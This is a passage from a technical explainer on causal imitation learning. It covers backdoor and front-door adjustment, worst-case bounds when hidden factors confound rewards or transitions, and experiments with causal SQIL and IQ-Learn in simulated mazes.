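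To do better than the gardener, the imitator must also know what kind of reward to expect. If both features are good, it should weed and water every morning. This policy scores 0.25 higher than the gardener on each feature, so its total reward is 0.25 higher however the weight is divided between them. If the gardener grows cacti, the same policy earns 0.25 less than the gardener, even though the diagram is correct and the log is unlimited.

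With a wrong reward class, the imitator can fail to match the expert even when copying would have guaranteed a match. In the bottom row, the class omits weeding, so the game gives the imitator no reason to weed. If it never weeds, it earns 0.5 under the first goal.

In the simulation, the causal version of multiplicative weights earned 0.98, compared with 0.75 for the expert. Ordinary cloning earned 0.70 and the ordinary game 0.72.

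Ruan and colleagues also used recordings of real motorway traffic, with an artificial reward based on the speeds of a car and the one ahead. The expert's average reward was 0.48, while ordinary cloning and the ordinary game both averaged 0.38. The causal game averaged 0.49 without information about the reward's form and 0.62 when given the constraint that the reward rises or falls steadily with the speeds.

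The 0.62 is the most any policy could earn, but the paper's description of the experiment doesn't match its reward equation. The paper reports a training bonus for driving faster, but in the equation, driving faster relative to the car ahead lowers the expected reward from 0.62 to 0.38. Another simulation, in which the imitator earned 0.80 and the expert 0.45, has a similar mismatch. The paper describes a bonus for setting two actions to 1, but its equations give an expected reward of 0.2 when the actions are equal and 0.8 when they differ. The garden simulation is therefore better evidence that knowing the reward's form helps.

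### Beyond the backdoor criterion

The game can still work when no scope passes the backdoor criterion, as long as the observer could compute every available policy's return if the reward were recorded. Ruan and colleagues prove that in that case the imitator's return has the same form as before, with a different $\rho_\pi$, and give an algorithm that searches for scopes with this property.

In the front-door case, the action affects the reward only through a recorded variable $Z$, and a hidden factor affects both the expert's action and the reward. The formula becomes

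$$\rho_\pi(x,z)=P(x)\sum_{x'}P(z\mid x')\,\pi(x').$$

Here $x$ is the expert's action, which matters because it carries information about the hidden factor. The imitator's action $x'$ changes only $Z$.

The value of this game can be positive, in which case no policy is guaranteed to match the expert. Knowledge of the reward sometimes restores the guarantee. In one of the paper's simulations, the expert chooses 0 in 60% of cases and 1 in the rest, $Z$ equals the action 75% of the time, and the expert earns 0.60. Copying the expert's frequencies earns 0.525, and without any knowledge of the reward, the worst-case gap is positive.

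Now suppose the observer knows that $Z=0$ is never worse than $Z=1$, and the imitator always chooses 0. In the 60% of cases where the expert would have chosen 0, $Z$ is 0 just as often as before. In the other 40%, the frequency of $Z=0$ rises from 25% to 75%. The imitator therefore does at least as well as the expert under every reward in the class, and it earns 0.625 under the true reward. Two other front-door simulations in the paper are less informative because the expert's action in them is independent of the hidden factor, so there is no distortion to correct.

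### Bounding what the log cannot determine

Sometimes the observer could not compute a policy's return even if the reward were recorded. The observer can then use partial identification, which finds the range of values compatible with the data. *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this to an expert who sees both the state and a fresh hidden factor at every step.

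Suppose a doctor gives a drug to 60% of patients in a certain state, and their average outcome is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If everyone in that state received the drug, those 60% would still average 0.9, but the other 40% could average anything from 0 to 1. The overall average must therefore lie between 0.54 and 0.94. In general, if $\tilde R(s,x)$ is the expert's average reward after action $x$ in state $s$, the reward for always taking $x$ there satisfies

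$$\tilde R(s,x)\,P(x\mid s)\;\le\;R(s,x)\;\le\;\tilde R(s,x)\,P(x\mid s)+1-P(x\mid s).$$

The same reasoning gives bounds on the transition law.

Ruan and colleagues prove that no policy is guaranteed to match the expert if hidden factors may affect both rewards and transitions. For any log in which every combination of state, action and reward has positive probability, some environment that fits the log makes every imitator do worse than the expert. With a single decision, this follows from the lower bound. In the worst case, an imitator that chooses $x$ with probability $\pi(x\mid s)$ in state $s$ earns $\sum_x\tilde R(s,x)P(x\mid s)\pi(x\mid s)$. The expert earns the same sum without the factor $\pi(x\mid s)$, which is never above 1 and can't equal 1 for two different actions.

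The paper therefore treats two intermediate cases. In one, hidden factors affect only the rewards. The observer then knows how often each policy visits each state and minimises the worst-case gap

$$\nu=\min_\pi\max_{\tilde R\in\mathcal R}\sum_{s,x}\tilde R(s,x)\,P(x\mid s)\,\big[\rho(s)-\pi(x\mid s)\,\rho_\pi(s)\big],$$

where $\rho(s)$ and $\rho_\pi(s)$ are the expert's and the imitator's discounted visits to $s$. If $\nu$ is zero or negative, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert. Otherwise, there is no such guarantee.

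That condition is hard to meet. The one-decision argument relied only on uncertainty about the reward, so it applies here too. But over several steps, the imitator can make up for the loss by reaching better states more often. In one of the paper's simulations, almost all reward comes from one action in one of two states. An imitator that always takes that action there, and otherwise takes the action most likely to lead back, is guaranteed about 0.28 per step in the long run, while the expert earns 0.26. This works only if the observer knows where the reward comes from. If the class includes the possibility that the expert earns the same positive amount whatever it does, and the expert uses more than one action in every state, $\nu$ is always positive.

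CAIL-R, the adversarial version for this case, multiplies the imitator's term in the classifier's objective by $P(x\mid s)$. It returns a policy whether or not $\nu$ is positive, so a completed run doesn't show that the guarantee holds.

In the other case, hidden factors affect only the transitions. The CAIL-T algorithm assumes the least favourable transitions that fit the log. It gives each next state its minimum probability and assigns the remaining probability to the worst state. Suppose the expert takes an action half the time, and the action leads to a state worth 0.8 in 90% of those cases and to a state worth 0.2 in the rest. If the logged frequencies were the true probabilities, the action's average value would be 0.74. In the worst case, the better state has a probability of only 0.45, and the average falls to 0.47. Again, the imitator has a guarantee only if it matches the expert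 under these worst-case transitions.

In 1,000 randomly generated environments where hidden factors affected both rewards and transitions, the imitators consistently performed worse than the expert. In the intermediate cases, the new algorithms outperformed cloning and ordinary adversarial imitation in a driving task and in a simulation based on intensive-care records. These comparisons support planning for the worst case but don't show how often $\nu$ is low enough for the guarantee to apply.

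### Longer tasks

Tagor and colleagues found that causal cloning and the causal adversarial method became less reliable as tasks grew longer. Causal cloning drifted away from the expert's path and couldn't recover. The adversarial method explored poorly because it learned only from fresh attempts, and the classifier provided no useful signal about the end of a maze until the robot reached it. In the large ant maze, the method learned to navigate only about the first two-thirds of the route.

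They therefore applied causal adjustment to two methods that store and reuse past experience. SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) gives every expert step a reward of 1 and every imitator step a reward of 0, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus on both sets of steps. Its action values carry reward information back from later steps to earlier ones. IQ-Learn (inverse soft-Q learning) learns a single action-value function $Q$, which determines both a policy and an implied reward, $Q$ minus the discounted value of the next state. The causal versions change only the input, leaving out the misleading sensor and adding a short window of past observations and actions.

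The tests used the ant and humanoid mazes from the previous section, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps for the ant and 2,000 for the humanoid. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

| Task | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal adversarial | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 39.8 | 7.3 | 45.0 | 58.9 |
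| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 10.4 | 0 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

As before, the wind or tremors changed after training. The non-causal versions of all four methods never succeeded in the ant mazes, and their best result in the humanoid mazes was 5.4%.

On the three tasks that the expert solved at least a third of the time, causal SQIL and causal IQ-Learn each averaged about 86% of the expert's success rate. Causal SQIL beat the expert in the medium ant maze by 3.1 percentage points, a little over twice the standard error of the difference. Causal IQ-Learn's 3-point lead in the large ant maze could be due to chance, as could the one-point leads in the bottom row. Neither method uses knowledge of the reward's form, so the guarantee of exceeding the expert doesn't explain these results.

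Window length also mattered. In the large ant maze, windows of 1 to 10 steps worked best. Most methods did much worse with no history or with 100 steps, although cloning still did well with 100.

### Where the diagram comes from

The backdoor and front-door guarantees all require someone to supply a causal diagram. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their approach as complementary to methods that replace the diagram with other assumptions. For instance, *Deconfounding Imitation Learning* (2022) trains a model to infer the expert's hidden information, along with a policy that uses the inferred values. Tagor and colleagues say such methods typically need assumptions about the environment's long-run behaviour.

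Researchers can test parts of a diagram against data. Ruan and colleagues ran a standard causal discovery algorithm, which looks for patterns of statistical independence, on the motorway recordings. It found that the speed of the car ahead was independent of the following car's earlier accelerations, as they assume in their diagram. They also cite traffic research for this assumption. They placed no restrictions on the relations among the following car's own variables.

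But whether imitation works depends on the paths that lead to the reward, and the log doesn't contain the reward. Suppose the garden log recorded only watering. A gardener who waters on mornings off and one who waters after dry nights would both water half the time, so their logs would look the same. If the plants thrive only with exactly one source of water, copying earns 0.5, which matches the first gardener but falls short of the second, who earns 1.

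The approach for Markov decision processes needs a less detailed diagram, but the observer must still know whether hidden factors affect the rewards or the transitions. If the observer can't rule out either, the impossibility result still applies.

Running the imitator under changed conditions can reveal some mistakes, as it did with the compass in the ant mazes. But an observer running such a test needs a way to measure success, which the log alone doesn't provide.
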